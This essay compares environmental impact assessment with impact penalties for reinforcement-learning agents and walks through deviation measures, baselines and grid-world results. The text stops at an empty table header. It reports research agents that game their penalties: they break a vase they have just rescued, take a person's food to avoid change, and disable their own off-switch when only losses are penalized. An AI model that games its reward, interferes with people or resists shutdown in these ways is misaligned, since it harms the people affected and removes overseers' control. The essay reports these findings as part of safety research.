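# What cumulative and indirect effects assessment implies for penalizing an AI agent's long-run consequences

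## How environmental assessment and AI impact penalties work

Environmental assessment is the formal study of a project's likely effects before anyone approves it. Governments have required it for more than fifty years for projects such as roads, dams, mines and power plants. Impact penalties come from a younger field, AI safety research. An AI agent is a program that chooses actions to collect reward, a numerical score. An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from that score according to how much the agent has changed its environment. The two practices developed separately, but both have to deal with acts that can look harmless at the time and cause damage later, somewhere else, or only in combination with other acts.

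*Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), the Council on Environmental Quality's handbook for US federal agencies, opens with a large example of cumulative effects, the San Francisco Bay estuary. More than 400 federal, state and local agencies make decisions that may affect a single mile of the bay's delta. Each regulates its own piece, and the estuary as a whole is now heavily modified. The ecologist William Odum called this pattern "the tyranny of small decisions."

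### Environmental assessment

Environmental assessment began with the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. US states copied it and other countries followed in the 1970s and 1980s. At least 180 countries now prescribe some form of assessment in national law, according to *The Latent Potential of Cumulative Effects Concepts* (Nelson and Shirley, 2022). Details vary, but the steps are much the same everywhere. Suppose a highway agency wants to build a bypass around a town.

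1. Screening. The agency decides whether the bypass needs an assessment, and how thorough a one. In US practice some categories of action skip the process because agencies have found that they do no significant harm, singly or together. A doubtful case gets a short document, and a project with significant effects gets a full environmental impact statement. (US law calls the short document an "environmental assessment," which is a narrower use of the term than the usual one.)

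2. Scoping. The agency settles which actions, alternatives and effects to study. If it draws the limits too widely the study becomes unmanageable, and if it draws them too narrowly the study misses something important. The features whose condition it chooses to assess, say a trout stream and the town's air, are the valued components.

3. Baseline. Analysts describe the stream and the air as they are, how they have been changing, and what would become of them without the bypass.

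4. Prediction. Analysts trace cause and effect from the road to the runoff, from the runoff to the stream, and from the stream to the trout. They use models and past trends, and fall back on scenarios where the uncertainty is large.

5. Significance. The agency judges whether the predicted changes are serious enough to matter. The US rules asked it to consider both the setting of an effect and its severity, since the loss of a few acres of marsh means more in a valley that has little marsh left.

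6. Mitigation. The agency looks for ways to reduce the harm. It can avoid an effect altogether by choosing another route, build a smaller road, repair what the work damages, maintain the site over the years, or compensate by restoring a stream somewhere else.

7. Follow-up. Once the road is open, somebody monitors whether the predictions were right and whether the mitigation works, and changes the management of the site if not.

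Officials make the decision before follow-up begins, usually after the public has had a chance to comment. According to Nelson and Shirley, they must genuinely consider the environmental effects, but the law generally does not require them to reach a specific outcome. An agency can predict serious damage to the trout, publish that prediction, and build the bypass anyway. Congress has been reworking the 1969 Act, and on 3 December 2026 President Trump signed a permitting law that amends it, as Geman reported in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill* (2026). The drafting still reflected a duty to consider. In a substitute text for the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), four senators described the Act as a procedure that ends in an "informational document" and mandates no particular outcome.

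Assessors classify effects by how they arise. The classic definitions date from 1978 and come from the regulations of the US Council on Environmental Quality, which the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 set up. They appear in the part of the regulations titled *Terminology and Index* (2010).

A direct effect occurs at the same time and place as the action that causes it. When a crew fells a row of oaks to clear the route, the loss of the oaks is a direct effect of the bypass.

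An indirect effect also comes from the action, but later in time or farther away. It counts only if it is "reasonably foreseeable," the legal test of whether a future effect is likely enough to assess. The standard example is the shops that developers build beside a new highway. The highway agency did not build them, but they would probably not be there without the road. Effects like this are easy to leave out. The Council on Environmental Quality recounts a case from around 1991 in which state coastal managers complained because the impact statement for rerouting and expanding a highway had not considered growth that would exceed the state's planning limits by 100 percent.

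A cumulative effect is what the action does to the environment when added to other "past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions," whoever carries them out. For example, farms, households, and factories may each draw a modest amount of water from an aquifer but together lower the water table. The 1978 phrase for such actions is "individually minor but collectively significant." A single actor can also produce a cumulative effect by repetition, as when salt from a road through a national park keeps draining onto the plants beside it.

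The categories overlap. The shops are an indirect effect of the bypass, and the runoff from their parking lots adds to the cumulative effect on the stream. Harm can also continue after the action ends, as when acid drains from a mine long after the mining company has left.

The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the rules that contained these definitions, but the ideas had long since spread beyond those rules. Nelson and Shirley searched the laws of 195 nations and found provisions on cumulative effects in 113. That count doesn't measure how well countries apply the provisions, and Nelson and Shirley expect them to achieve little against cumulative harm without better implementation.

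### Impact penalties

Most work on impact penalties concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process.

At each time step the environment is in a state s, a full description that includes where the agent and the vase are and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state, possibly partly by chance. A reward that arrives k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.35 today, and a penalty that arrives ten steps from now is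 discounted by the same factor. The agent also has a do-nothing action, which has the same effect as switching it off for one step.

This model gives an agent no reason to be careful about things the reward leaves out. If an agent is rewarded only for getting from one point to another as fast as possible, it will break a vase that stands on the shortest path. Researchers call the breakage a side effect. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Victoria Krakovna explained a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective.

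A rule against breaking vases can be enough for an agent with a narrow job in a place its designers know well. But the room also contains lamps, cables and a cat, and each needs its own rule. Designers tend to discover missing rules by trial and error, and Krakovna and colleagues doubt that this approach will keep up as environments grow more complex and varied.

A blanket rule against irreversible change removes the need for the list, but it also blocks tasks that people want done. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, which is irreversible, so the rule would forbid the task. The designers want a rule that protects the vase but lets the agent break the eggs, without having to mention either.

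Krakovna argued on AXRP that human values are complicated and hard to write down, while a general rule such as "have a low impact" might be easier to capture. An agent that followed such a rule might not do exactly what people want, but it could at least avoid catastrophes. This is more a hope than a result, and Krakovna thought in the same interview that a useful penalty would probably need some information about human preferences.

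The general form of the penalty is simple. In place of the task reward alone, the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · d(s, s′)

Here s′ is the baseline, the state of affairs with which designers compare the actual one. The deviation measure, d, is a formula for how far apart the two are. The penalty strength, β, sets how heavily that distance weighs against the task reward. (Krakovna and colleagues apply d to the state that follows the action, so the agent pays for what it has just brought about.)

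The same formula can lead an agent to spare the vase but break the eggs. In an example with invented numbers, the straight path earns 10 before any penalty, the detour earns 9, breaking the vase is a deviation of 1, and the penalty weight β is 3. Walking through the vase then earns 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent takes the detour. If an omelette earns 20 and breaking the eggs is also a deviation of 1, cooking earns 20 − 3 = 17 and standing idle earns 0, so the agent cooks. With β at 0.5, the agent breaks the vase, because the straight path still earns 9.5 after the penalty. With β at 25, cooking earns −5, so the agent stands idle.

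The formula contains no information about which kinds of breakage people object to. It separates the two cases only because the agent gains so little from the shortcut and so much from the omelette. If the agent had to break a vase to complete a valuable enough task, it would do so.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

In both of those examples the damage is visible as soon as the agent acts. Krakovna and colleagues use a conveyor belt to show what goes wrong when the damage appears later. An agent puts a vase on a moving belt, and two steps later the vase reaches the end and breaks. Several baselines are in use. Suppose the designers choose the state that would hold if the agent had done nothing in its latest step but had still taken all its earlier actions. For simplicity, let d be the number of vases broken in the actual state but not in the baseline.

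| Step | What the agent does | Actual state | Baseline: nothing done in this step | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Puts the vase on the belt | Vase intact, on the belt | Vase intact, on the floor | 0 |
| 2 | Walks away | Vase intact, near the end of the belt | Vase intact, near the end of the belt | 0 |
| 3 | Keeps walking | Vase broken | Vase broken | 0 |

The agent has destroyed a vase and received no penalty. At step 1 there was no damage to penalize. By step 3 the vase had broken, but it would have broken whether or not the agent did anything in that step, so the baseline includes the breakage too. A more sensitive d that also registered the vase's location would give a small penalty at step 1 for moving it, but would give the same penalty for moving it to a safe shelf.

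Krakovna and colleagues address this problem by simulating future effects before applying the penalty. At step 1 they run two simulations, called inaction rollouts, in which the agent does nothing more. One starts from the actual state and the other from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first and stays whole in the second, and the agent receives a penalty for that difference when it puts the vase on the belt.

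Krakovna described a harder, household version on AXRP, in which an agent sent to the store leaves the front door open. Later the wind may knock things over, or a burglar may walk in. An environmental assessor would call the burglary an indirect effect because it happens after the act and depends on another person's choice. A rollout would include the burglary only if the simulation modeled burglars.

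Roads raise a problem much like the one with the belt. When a bypass opens, the land beside it is still fields. Ten years later there are shops, and analysts who assess the next project by describing present conditions will record the shops as part of the setting. Nelson and Shirley note that assessment without a cumulative part may treat the effects of other actions as "context" or "existing circumstances." Treating this as the same error as the one on the belt is an inference from one field to the other, but the mechanism seems to match, because in both cases the harm becomes part of the comparison state before anyone attributes it to the act that caused it.

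### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The two fields share more than this one error. In both, someone predicts the state an action will lead to, compares it with a baseline state, and weighs the difference against the benefit. US assessors used a no-action alternative as the baseline, and AI researchers often use the do-nothing action. The choice of valued components determines which differences matter, as the choice of d does in a penalty. A judgment of significance has roughly the same role as β, though it is expressed in words rather than as a number. These pairings are again inferences, and some are looser than others. For instance, Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that the meaning of doing nothing is clear in a toy environment but much less clear for a machine working in the real world.

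The comparison between environmental assessments and impact penalties fails because their results are used differently. An assessment informs a human decision, and its readers can notice that a chapter is thin, ask for more, or discount a forecast that looks too optimistic. A penalty goes directly into the score the agent is trying to raise, without that kind of review. The agent will lower the penalty in any way its designers have left open, including ways that no sensible person would have thought to rule out.

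In a small demonstration by Krakovna and colleagues, the vase this time starts on the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The baseline is the world in which the agent has done nothing since the start, so the vase breaks. After the agent has saved the vase and collected its reward, it continues to be penalized because an intact vase departs from the baseline. The way to end the penalty is to put the vase back on the belt and let it break. The agents in the experiments did this whenever taking the vase off incurred any penalty. An official who read in an environmental impact statement that a project would save a vase would not conclude that the vase should be broken afterward.

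The task reward could be exploited in a similar way. Krakovna recalled on AXRP that in the first version of this environment, the agent repeatedly put the vase on the belt and took it off. The fix was to arrange the belt so that the agent could never catch up with the vase again. These experiments used simple learning agents in tiny grid worlds, so they cannot show how often a more capable system would behave like this. They do show that a penalty can create a new harm, because without the penalty the agent would have had no reason to put the vase back.

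People game environmental assessments too. The 1978 definitions already barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by calling an action temporary or by "breaking it down into small component parts," presumably because the drafters expected somebody to try. But a person who splits a highway into five short projects has to get all five past officials, the public and perhaps a court, any of whom may notice the split. In a typical year in the 1990s, US agencies prepared about 45,000 short assessments and 450 full impact statements, by the Council on Environmental Quality's count. An agent under an impact penalty faces a new calculation at every time step, so its conduct is already divided into small parts when the penalty is applied.

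Fifty years of environmental assessment provide fairly good evidence about which effects people overlook, but weak evidence about what a particular penalty formula would lead an agent to do. A phrase like "reasonably foreseeable" can be useful in assessment even though it is vague, because officials and judges interpret it case by case. Before it can go into a penalty, somebody has to turn it into numbers, and the agent will then exploit any gap between the numbers and what the phrase meant. The Council on Environmental Quality told its practitioners to aim for a better decision rather than a perfect analysis. That is sound advice when a person reviews the analysis before acting, but less reassuring when an agent is optimizing the analysis itself.

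Anyone who designs or judges a long-horizon penalty has to choose what to protect, what to compare the outcome with, and how far ahead and how widely to look. They also have to decide how to treat effects that pass through other people's decisions, how to add up small effects, how much change is too much, and how to check the predictions afterward.

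## Choosing what to protect

A bypass changes thousands of things, from beetle habitats to house prices, and no agency can study them all. Assessors therefore choose a short list of valued components and predict what will happen to those. If they leave something off the list, the road can destroy it without the assessment recording the loss. AI researchers have mostly looked for a deviation measure that needs no such list.

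### How assessors make the list

British Columbia revised its instructions in May 2026, and the provincial government's *Process Planning Guide* (2026) explains in detail how to choose what to protect. A company that wants to build a mine starts with a standard list from the province's Environmental Assessment Office and can argue for changes. The office decides the final list. It takes advice from other government agencies and sometimes from a committee of local people, tries to reach consensus with the First Nations taking part, and gives the public at least 30 days to comment on the draft.

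For each candidate, the office asks whether it is present in the area, whether the project could affect it directly or through a chain of causes, whether residents or First Nations have raised it, whether other activities already put it under stress, and whether anyone can measure it. The Government of British Columbia prefers a few well-defined components to a longer list of less suitable ones, and it lets one component stand in for another. For example, stream-bed invertebrates need not be on the list if fish are, because assessors have to study the invertebrates anyway to predict the effects on the fish.

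Each component then needs indicators, which are measurable quantities. For grizzly bears in the province's northeast, regional experts recommended four, including road density and hunting density. A penalty formula needs indicators too, because its inputs have to be numbers.

The list matters more in cumulative effects assessment, because the analysis starts from the affected resource instead of the project. Suppose five dams stand on one river and each lets 90 percent of migrating fish through. Five separate assessments will each find a loss of 10 percent, but an analyst who starts from the fish will find that only 59 percent get past all five dams (0.9 to the fifth power). The numbers are invented, but the Council on Environmental Quality gives dams that block fish in the same river basin as a typical cumulative problem. It advises analysts to study the whole area where a resource is affected,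 for as long as the effects last. The usual impact penalty is closer to the five separate assessments, since it penalizes one agent for the difference its own action makes.

### What assessors leave out

Ball (2011), in *Scaling-Up Valued Ecosystem Components for Use in Watershed Cumulative Effects Assessment*, compared 35 environmental impact statements from the South Saskatchewan River watershed in western Canada, dating from 1996 to 2007. Thirty covered surface water quality, but only 15 covered surface water quantity and 8 covered groundwater quantity, even though the region's water supply was under growing stress.

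Ball's main explanation is the law. Canada's Fisheries Act makes it an offence to let harmful substances into surface water, and water-related components with this kind of legal protection appeared more than twice as often as others. But taking water out of the river only required a licence. The assessments for an irrigation expansion, a slaughterhouse and a biofuel plant all cited water licensing as the reason for not assessing withdrawals. The assessment for a gas project cited an agreement that allowed each province to cut the river's flow by half. So nobody studied how these withdrawals would affect life in the river.

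British Columbia's current questions partly allow the same reasoning. The office asks whether a binding legal requirement already protects a component. If one does, the component may not need more analysis. That makes sense for a pollutant with a sound standard but works badly for water, because a licence limits what one user takes, while the river's condition depends on what all users take.

Ball also found that the list depended on who prepared it. For projects involving construction in streams, the federal fisheries department did not consider biodiversity, though other agencies did. Statements prepared with some public consultation covered nine components that appeared in none of the others. This suggests that consultation caused the difference but does not establish it, because all of the more thorough assessments included consultation, compared with 23 percent of the short ones, and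 thorough assessments cover more components anyway. Among the short assessments alone, those whose preparers thought consultation might have affected the list had about twice as many components as those without consultation, but the first group contained only a few projects.

A list can also leave out whatever is hard to measure. The Government of British Columbia's overview of its cumulative effects framework includes being mappable among its selection criteria and public data as a further consideration. A trout stream is easier to map than a family's attachment to a fishing place. However, the province's 2026 guidance says that missing data should not keep a component out if the project is likely to affect it. Some Canadian work asks people first. Kwon (2016) designed a selection method around a First Nation's perspectives, values and knowledge, and the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada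 uses its *Worksheet on Valued Components* to ask communities what is important to them.

### Four measures that need no list

An AI designer could copy all this and give the agent a list of protected objects, but the agent would exploit any gap in the list. Researchers have proposed several measures meant to cover everything.

We can compare them using an example room with two vases, which the agent can break but cannot mend. The room has four possible states: both vases whole, only the left whole, only the right whole, and both broken. In the baseline, both are whole. All the numbers for this room are invented.

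The simplest measure is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x as the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the agent needs if it takes the best route and γ is a discount factor. The measure is then

d = 1 − R(s; s′)

where s is the actual state and s′ the baseline. If the agent could undo a change in two steps and γ is 0.9, then R is 0.81 and the deviation is 0.19. If it has broken a vase it can never get back, so R is 0 and the deviation is 1. If it breaks both vases the deviation is still 1. Once the agent has broken the first vase, the second is free.

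Relative reachability fixes this by considering every state instead of only the baseline. It is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each state x in the set of all states S:

d = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

If we ignore travel time for now, R is 1 for a state the agent can reach and 0 for one it cannot. From the baseline, the agent can reach all four states of the room. After breaking the left vase, it can reach only two, so the deviation is 2/4 = 0.5. After breaking both, it can reach only one, so the deviation is 3/4 = 0.75.

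The "max" in the formula means that a gain in one state cannot cancel a loss in another. A related quantity, empowerment, measures an agent's control over its future, roughly how many different outcomes it can reliably bring about. Krakovna and colleagues decided against penalizing a fall in empowerment because an agent could destroy one thing and replace it with another without being penalized, since its overall control would be unchanged. Environmental agencies accept some such swaps, such as a restored stream for a damaged one, but a person has to judge whether the exchange is fair.

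Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their measure, attainable utility, uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not pursuing but might be asked to pursue later. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could still collect for goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the do-nothing action. The deviation is

d = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

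Suppose the goals of putting flowers in the left vase, putting flowers in the right vase, and sweeping the floor are worth 8, 8 and 4 if the agent does nothing. Breaking the left vase reduces the first value from 8 to 0, so the deviation is 8/20 = 0.4. Breaking both vases at once gives a deviation of 16/20 = 0.8. Relative reachability is a special case of this approach, with one goal for each state and only losses counted.

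The attainable utility penalty counts gains as well as losses. If the agent picks up a better broom and sweeping is now worth 6 instead of 4, the penalty is 2/20 = 0.1. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that expects to be switched off would be able to achieve more if it disabled the switch, and a measure that counts only losses would not penalize this. In their tests, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while an agent penalized for changes in both directions left it alone, provided that it could simulate the consequences several steps ahead. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

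Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the question of why side effects matter at all. Their answer was that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterward. So they gave the agent a bonus for remaining able to do other tasks:

bonus = β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is now the number of steps to that task's goal. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. Here, β sets how much future tasks count relative to the current one.

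Suppose each of the two-vase room's four states (both vases whole, only the left broken, only the right broken, both broken) is equally likely to be the future goal, γ is 0.9, and breaking a vase takes one step. With both vases whole, the values of these goals are 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.81, which average about 0.90. With only the left vase broken, they are 0, 1, 0 and 0.9, which average 0.475. With both broken, the average is 0.25. If β is 1, an agent that breaks one vase loses about 0.43 when it finishes its task.

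| Measure | One vase broken | Both broken |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Attainable utility, three chosen goals | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fall in future-task bonus (rounded) | 0.43 | 0.65 |

The plain future-task bonus rewards the agent for stopping other people from using things up, such as food it might later have to fetch. To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added a baseline, so that the agent gets credit for a task only to the extent that the task would also have been possible by default. In an environment without chance events, this version gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

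The table also shows a risk of averaging over states. Under relative reachability, the penalty for breaking the second vase is 0.25, half the penalty for the first. In a room with ten vases, each new breakage halves the number of states still within reach, so the penalty falls from 0.5 for the first vase to about 0.001 for the tenth. The measure responds to the size of the damage, as its designers intended, but in a world like this it adds almost no penalty for the last vase. Under the three chosen goals, the penalty is the same for each vase.

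### The box and the coins

Krakovna and colleagues tested the first three measures in a small grid world where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route to the goal pushes the box down into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes the box to the right, where the agent can still move it. The agent earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. They scored its behavior 1 if it took the longer route and 0 if it put the box in the corner.

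Unreachability scored 0 under all three baselines, the same as no penalty at all, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 under all three. (Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the starting state and initial inaction baselines are identical.) Unreachability failed because the agent can't restore the exact starting state after pushing the box either way. Even after the careful push, it can return the box only by ending up on the other side of it. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one. These results used the best of eight penalty strengths, so a different strength would probably not have improved unreachability's score.

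The 2020 experiments used harder puzzles, such as Soko-coin, a variant of the warehouse game Sokoban. The agent collects two or three coins, with an equal number of boxes in the way. It can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes where it can never retrieve them. Krakovna and colleagues counted each such box as a side effect, and compared their bonus with an older one that rewards an agent for being able to return to the starting state.

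| Average side effects per episode | Box | Soko-coin, two boxes | Soko-coin, three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task bonus, exact | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future-task bonus, learned | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The bonus for being able to return had no effect in these puzzles. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the agent has to give up the bonus to do its job, and after that it has no reason to be careful.

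The exact future-task method avoided every side effect wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a puzzle with only three boxes and three coins. The learned version instead used a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could reach a sample of goals. It prevented about three quarters of the side effects in the two-box puzzle and about two thirds in the three-box one, though two puzzles are too few to establish a trend. Larger worlds would require this approximation, which still left about one box stuck per episode.

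These grid-world results all date from 2018 to 2020. They are good evidence about the formulas, since a measure that cannot protect one box will not protect anything more complicated, but very weak evidence about agents built on language models, which work with files, accounts and messages. Nobody can list the states of a company's computer system, let alone average over them, and Krakovna and colleagues described the exact form of relative reachability as intractable beyond grid worlds. Attainable utility seems easier to carry over because it needs only a set of goals, which for a coding agent might include restoring last night's backup or running the test suite. This is an inference from the formula, and the grid experiments did not test it.

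### A list, an average, or something in between

An average over states is attractive because nobody has to say what matters. Even random goals can work. Turner and colleagues generated auxiliary goals by giving each state an arbitrary score between 0 and 1, and found that five were enough to produce careful behavior. They explain this by the correlation between goals. A box stuck in a corner interferes with a great many goals, so protecting a few arbitrary ones tends to protect the one people actually have.

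But an average that ignores human values will often get the proportions wrong. For example, a room with a cat, alive or dead, and a paint pot that can stand in any of fifty places has 100 possible states. If the agent kills the cat, it loses the 50 states with a live cat, and the relative reachability penalty is 0.5. If it wedges the pot permanently behind a radiator, it loses the 98 states in which the pot is somewhere else, and the penalty is 0.98. The penalty for the pot is nearly twice as large because the pot has more possible positions. A penalty based on random goals distorts the proportions even more. Ignoring travel time, the best score among 50 random states is almost as high as the best among 100, so killing the cat lowers the agent's best achievable score by only about 1 percent, while wedging the pot lowers it by about a third.

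A chosen list handles the cat example correctly from the start, but it fails as Ball's impact statements did, by omitting what nobody was obliged to think about. Using one listed item to stand in for others is also riskier with an agent than with an assessor. An assessor who lists fish still studies the invertebrates they eat, but an agent penalized for lowering the number of fish might restock the stream every week and let the invertebrates die.

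As a compromise, Krakovna and colleagues suggested keeping the sum over all states but giving each state a weight learned from human feedback. This would help where people care about particular states, but it would not fix the paint pot problem. Wherever the agent wedges the pot, it cuts off all the states with the pot in another place. Averaged over the fifty places, those states carry 98 percent of the weight, however people assign it. People want to express the goal "the cat is alive, wherever the pot happens to be." Fifty states satisfy that goal, and attainable utility can include it as a single item. Learning weights for goals therefore seems better than learning them for states. The 2020 proposal to learn the distribution of future tasks from people is a step in that direction, as long as the tasks can be broader than reaching one exact state.

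Learning weights from people also faces a more basic objection. An impact penalty is supposed to limit the damage when designers have misjudged what people want, but a penalty that depends on the same sort of judgment may repeat their mistake. This is a good reason not to rely on learned weights alone, but I don't think it is a reason to do without them, since the average over states can be wrong even when nobody has misjudged anything.

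The most defensible approach seems to be combining a short list of goals that people have chosen with a sample of arbitrary ones to catch what the list leaves out. British Columbia similarly starts from a standard list and adjusts it for each project. Turner and colleagues imagined a factory robot that first learns to handle vases, clean and make widgets, and is then penalized for anything that would make it worse at those jobs. Somebody would still have to pick the jobs, and they will have blind spots, as the fisheries department did with biodiversity. The people who live with the agent's effects, not only those who build it, should therefore have a say in the list.

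## Choosing what to compare the outcome with

A list of valued components settles which losses count, but measuring a loss also requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. If the trout in a stream have been declining for forty years, a new bypass can look harmless or disastrous depending on whether an analyst compares the stream after the road is built with the stream today, as it would have become without the road, or as it was before anyone built beside it. An impact penalty also depends on its baseline, and agents behave quite differently under different baselines even when the deviation measure stays the same.

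### Comparison states in environmental assessment

Suppose a marsh covered 100 hectares before farmers settled the valley and covers 60 today. Old drainage ditches are still shrinking it, so in twenty years it will be down to 50. If a company builds a warehouse beside it, it will be down to 45. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Compared with | Marsh in that state | Marsh with the warehouse | Loss |
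|---|---|---|---|
| Present conditions | 60 ha | 45 ha | 15 ha |
| The future without the project | 50 ha | 45 ha | 5 ha |
| Conditions before development | 100 ha | 45 ha | 55 ha |

Comparing the outcome with the future without the project isolates the warehouse's own effect, a loss of 5 hectares. Present conditions are easier to establish, because somebody can measure the marsh, but comparing the outcome with them adds 10 hectares that the ditches would have drained anyway. Using the present can also understate the damage. If the farmers had blocked their ditches and the marsh were recovering from 60 hectares toward 70, a warehouse that held it at 60 would seem to do no damage, though the marsh would end up 10 hectares smaller than it would have been without the warehouse.

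An official who knows the conditions before development can see how much of the marsh has already gone, and is more likely to ask whether losing a little more will wipe out its frogs. If the frogs need about 50 hectares to survive, losing the last 5 of the 55 hectares will wipe them out, though nobody would hold the warehouse company responsible for all 55. The drawback is that old records are often poor, and somebody has to choose which date counts as "before development".

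### How a new baseline absorbs old damage

Now suppose that eight projects, some years apart, each drain 5 hectares of the original 100, and that each analyst compares the result with conditions just before that project. The first analyst reports a loss of 5 percent. The eighth starts from 65 hectares and reports 7.7 percent. If officials regard anything under 10 percent as minor, they will approve all eight projects and the marsh will lose 40 percent of its area, even though every calculation is correct.

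In *Including Past and Present Impacts in Cumulative Impact Assessment*, a 1996 article in *Environmental Management*, L. N. McCold and J. W. Saulsbury argued for counting the earlier losses. Under their approach, the marsh's eighth analyst would report the 40 percent and the new project's share of it.

In 2013, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission gave Alabama Power Company a new 30-year license for its hydroelectric dams on the Coosa River in Alabama. The environmental review predicted a 100 percent "take" (a legal term that covers killing and harming) of multiple endangered mussels, a large loss of native fish, and long periods with dangerously little oxygen in the water. The Commission nevertheless concluded that the project would have no substantial impact. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviewed the license, wrote in *American Rivers v. Federal Energy Regulatory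 Commission* (2018) that the Commission had "declined to factor in the decades of environmental damage already wrought."

The omission was routine. *D.C. Circuit Sinks FERC Hydro License* (2018), an account by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the use of existing conditions as the Commission's longstanding practice. The Fish and Wildlife Service similarly left the construction of the dams in the 1920s out of its review of endangered species, according to *D.C. Circuit Vacates FERC Hydropower License* by another firm, Van Ness Feldman. The court threw out the license and sent the case back.

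Other judges had accepted the practice. According to the Hydropower Reform Coalition's *American Rivers v. FERC (II)* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held in 1999 that the Commission did not have to use a baseline from before the project. The court also let the Commission define "no action" as continued operation under the existing license. A third law firm, Morgan Lewis (2018), pointed out that the Coosa ruling broke with earlier decisions, including some by the court that issued it.

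There is a reasonable case for the Ninth Circuit's position, since the dams were built in the 1920s and the Commission only has to decide what happens next. But dams keep affecting a river after they are built. In a passage that Morgan Lewis quotes, the D.C. Circuit wrote of past actions that "had led to and were perpetuating" the river's damaged condition. A new license allows thirty more years of these effects, and an analyst who treats the degraded river as normal will not count them.

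The Coosa ruling is better evidence of how the error happens than of what US agencies must do today. The Council on Environmental Quality never meant its handbook on cumulative effects to be legally binding, and its rules requiring agencies to count past actions no longer apply.

### Three baselines for an agent

AI researchers have mostly used three baselines. The starting state baseline is the state of the world when the designers switched the agent on, similar to present conditions in an environmental assessment. It works when only the agent causes change. Otherwise, the agent can lower its penalty by preventing changes it did not cause, which is called interference. For example, if a person in the room is about to eat lunch, the meal will be permanently gone, so an agent penalized for changes to the room has a reason to take the plate away.

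The initial inaction baseline is the state that would hold if the agent had done nothing since the start. It resembles the future without the project. The person would still eat lunch, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. However, this baseline encourages offsetting, in which the agent undoes the results of its own actions, including wanted ones, to get back to the baseline, as when the agent put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

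The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would hold if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in its latest step. The agent is penalized for each action once, when it is rewarded for it, so it gains nothing by offsetting the action's effects later. But it also receives no further penalty for anything it has already set in motion.

None of the three corresponds to conditions before development, since all of them begin with the agent's own deployment.

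Krakovna and colleagues defined interference precisely in their 2020 paper on future tasks. They set the task reward to zero, so the agent has no job to do, and ask whether any behavior earns more reward than the default of doing nothing. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere even when no task requires it.

Their simplest example has two states, which we can picture as a full plate and an empty one. If the agent does nothing, somebody empties the plate. The agent can also hold on to it. Let F(0) be the probability that its next task needs the full plate and F(1) the probability that it needs the empty one. An agent with the plain future-task bonus, which has no baseline, does better by holding on whenever

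F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

With γ at 0.9, the agent will keep the food from the person unless a task that needs the empty plate is at least ten times as likely as one that needs the full plate. The threshold is this high because a full plate can become empty in one step, but eaten food can't be restored.

Adding an initial inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere. If a future task would take n steps from the actual state and n′ steps from the baseline, the agent's credit for it is γ raised to the larger of the two numbers. This is never more than γ to the power n′, the credit it gets for doing nothing, so interfering cannot increase its credit. The proof covers only worlds without chance events.

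Chance makes the comparison harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who, one time in ten, walks in and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the visitor alone on those occasions and protect the vase on the other nine, so it has to compare its effects with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. A simulator can do this by replaying the same random numbers, but it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator. Environmental analysts face a similar difficulty, though this parallel is an inference. If they assess a road's effect on a stream by comparing a drought year with an average year, they will attribute the drought's effects to the road.

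### The sushi and the vase

In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines with tabular Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each state and updates it from experience. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring at random less and less often, and not at all in the last 1,000. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. As in the box test, they kept the best of eight penalty strengths from 0.1 to 300. They also gave the agent a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing.

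In the Sushi world, a dish moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry person. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. In the Vase world, the agent earns 50 points for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

| World and deviation measure | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
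|---|---|---|---|
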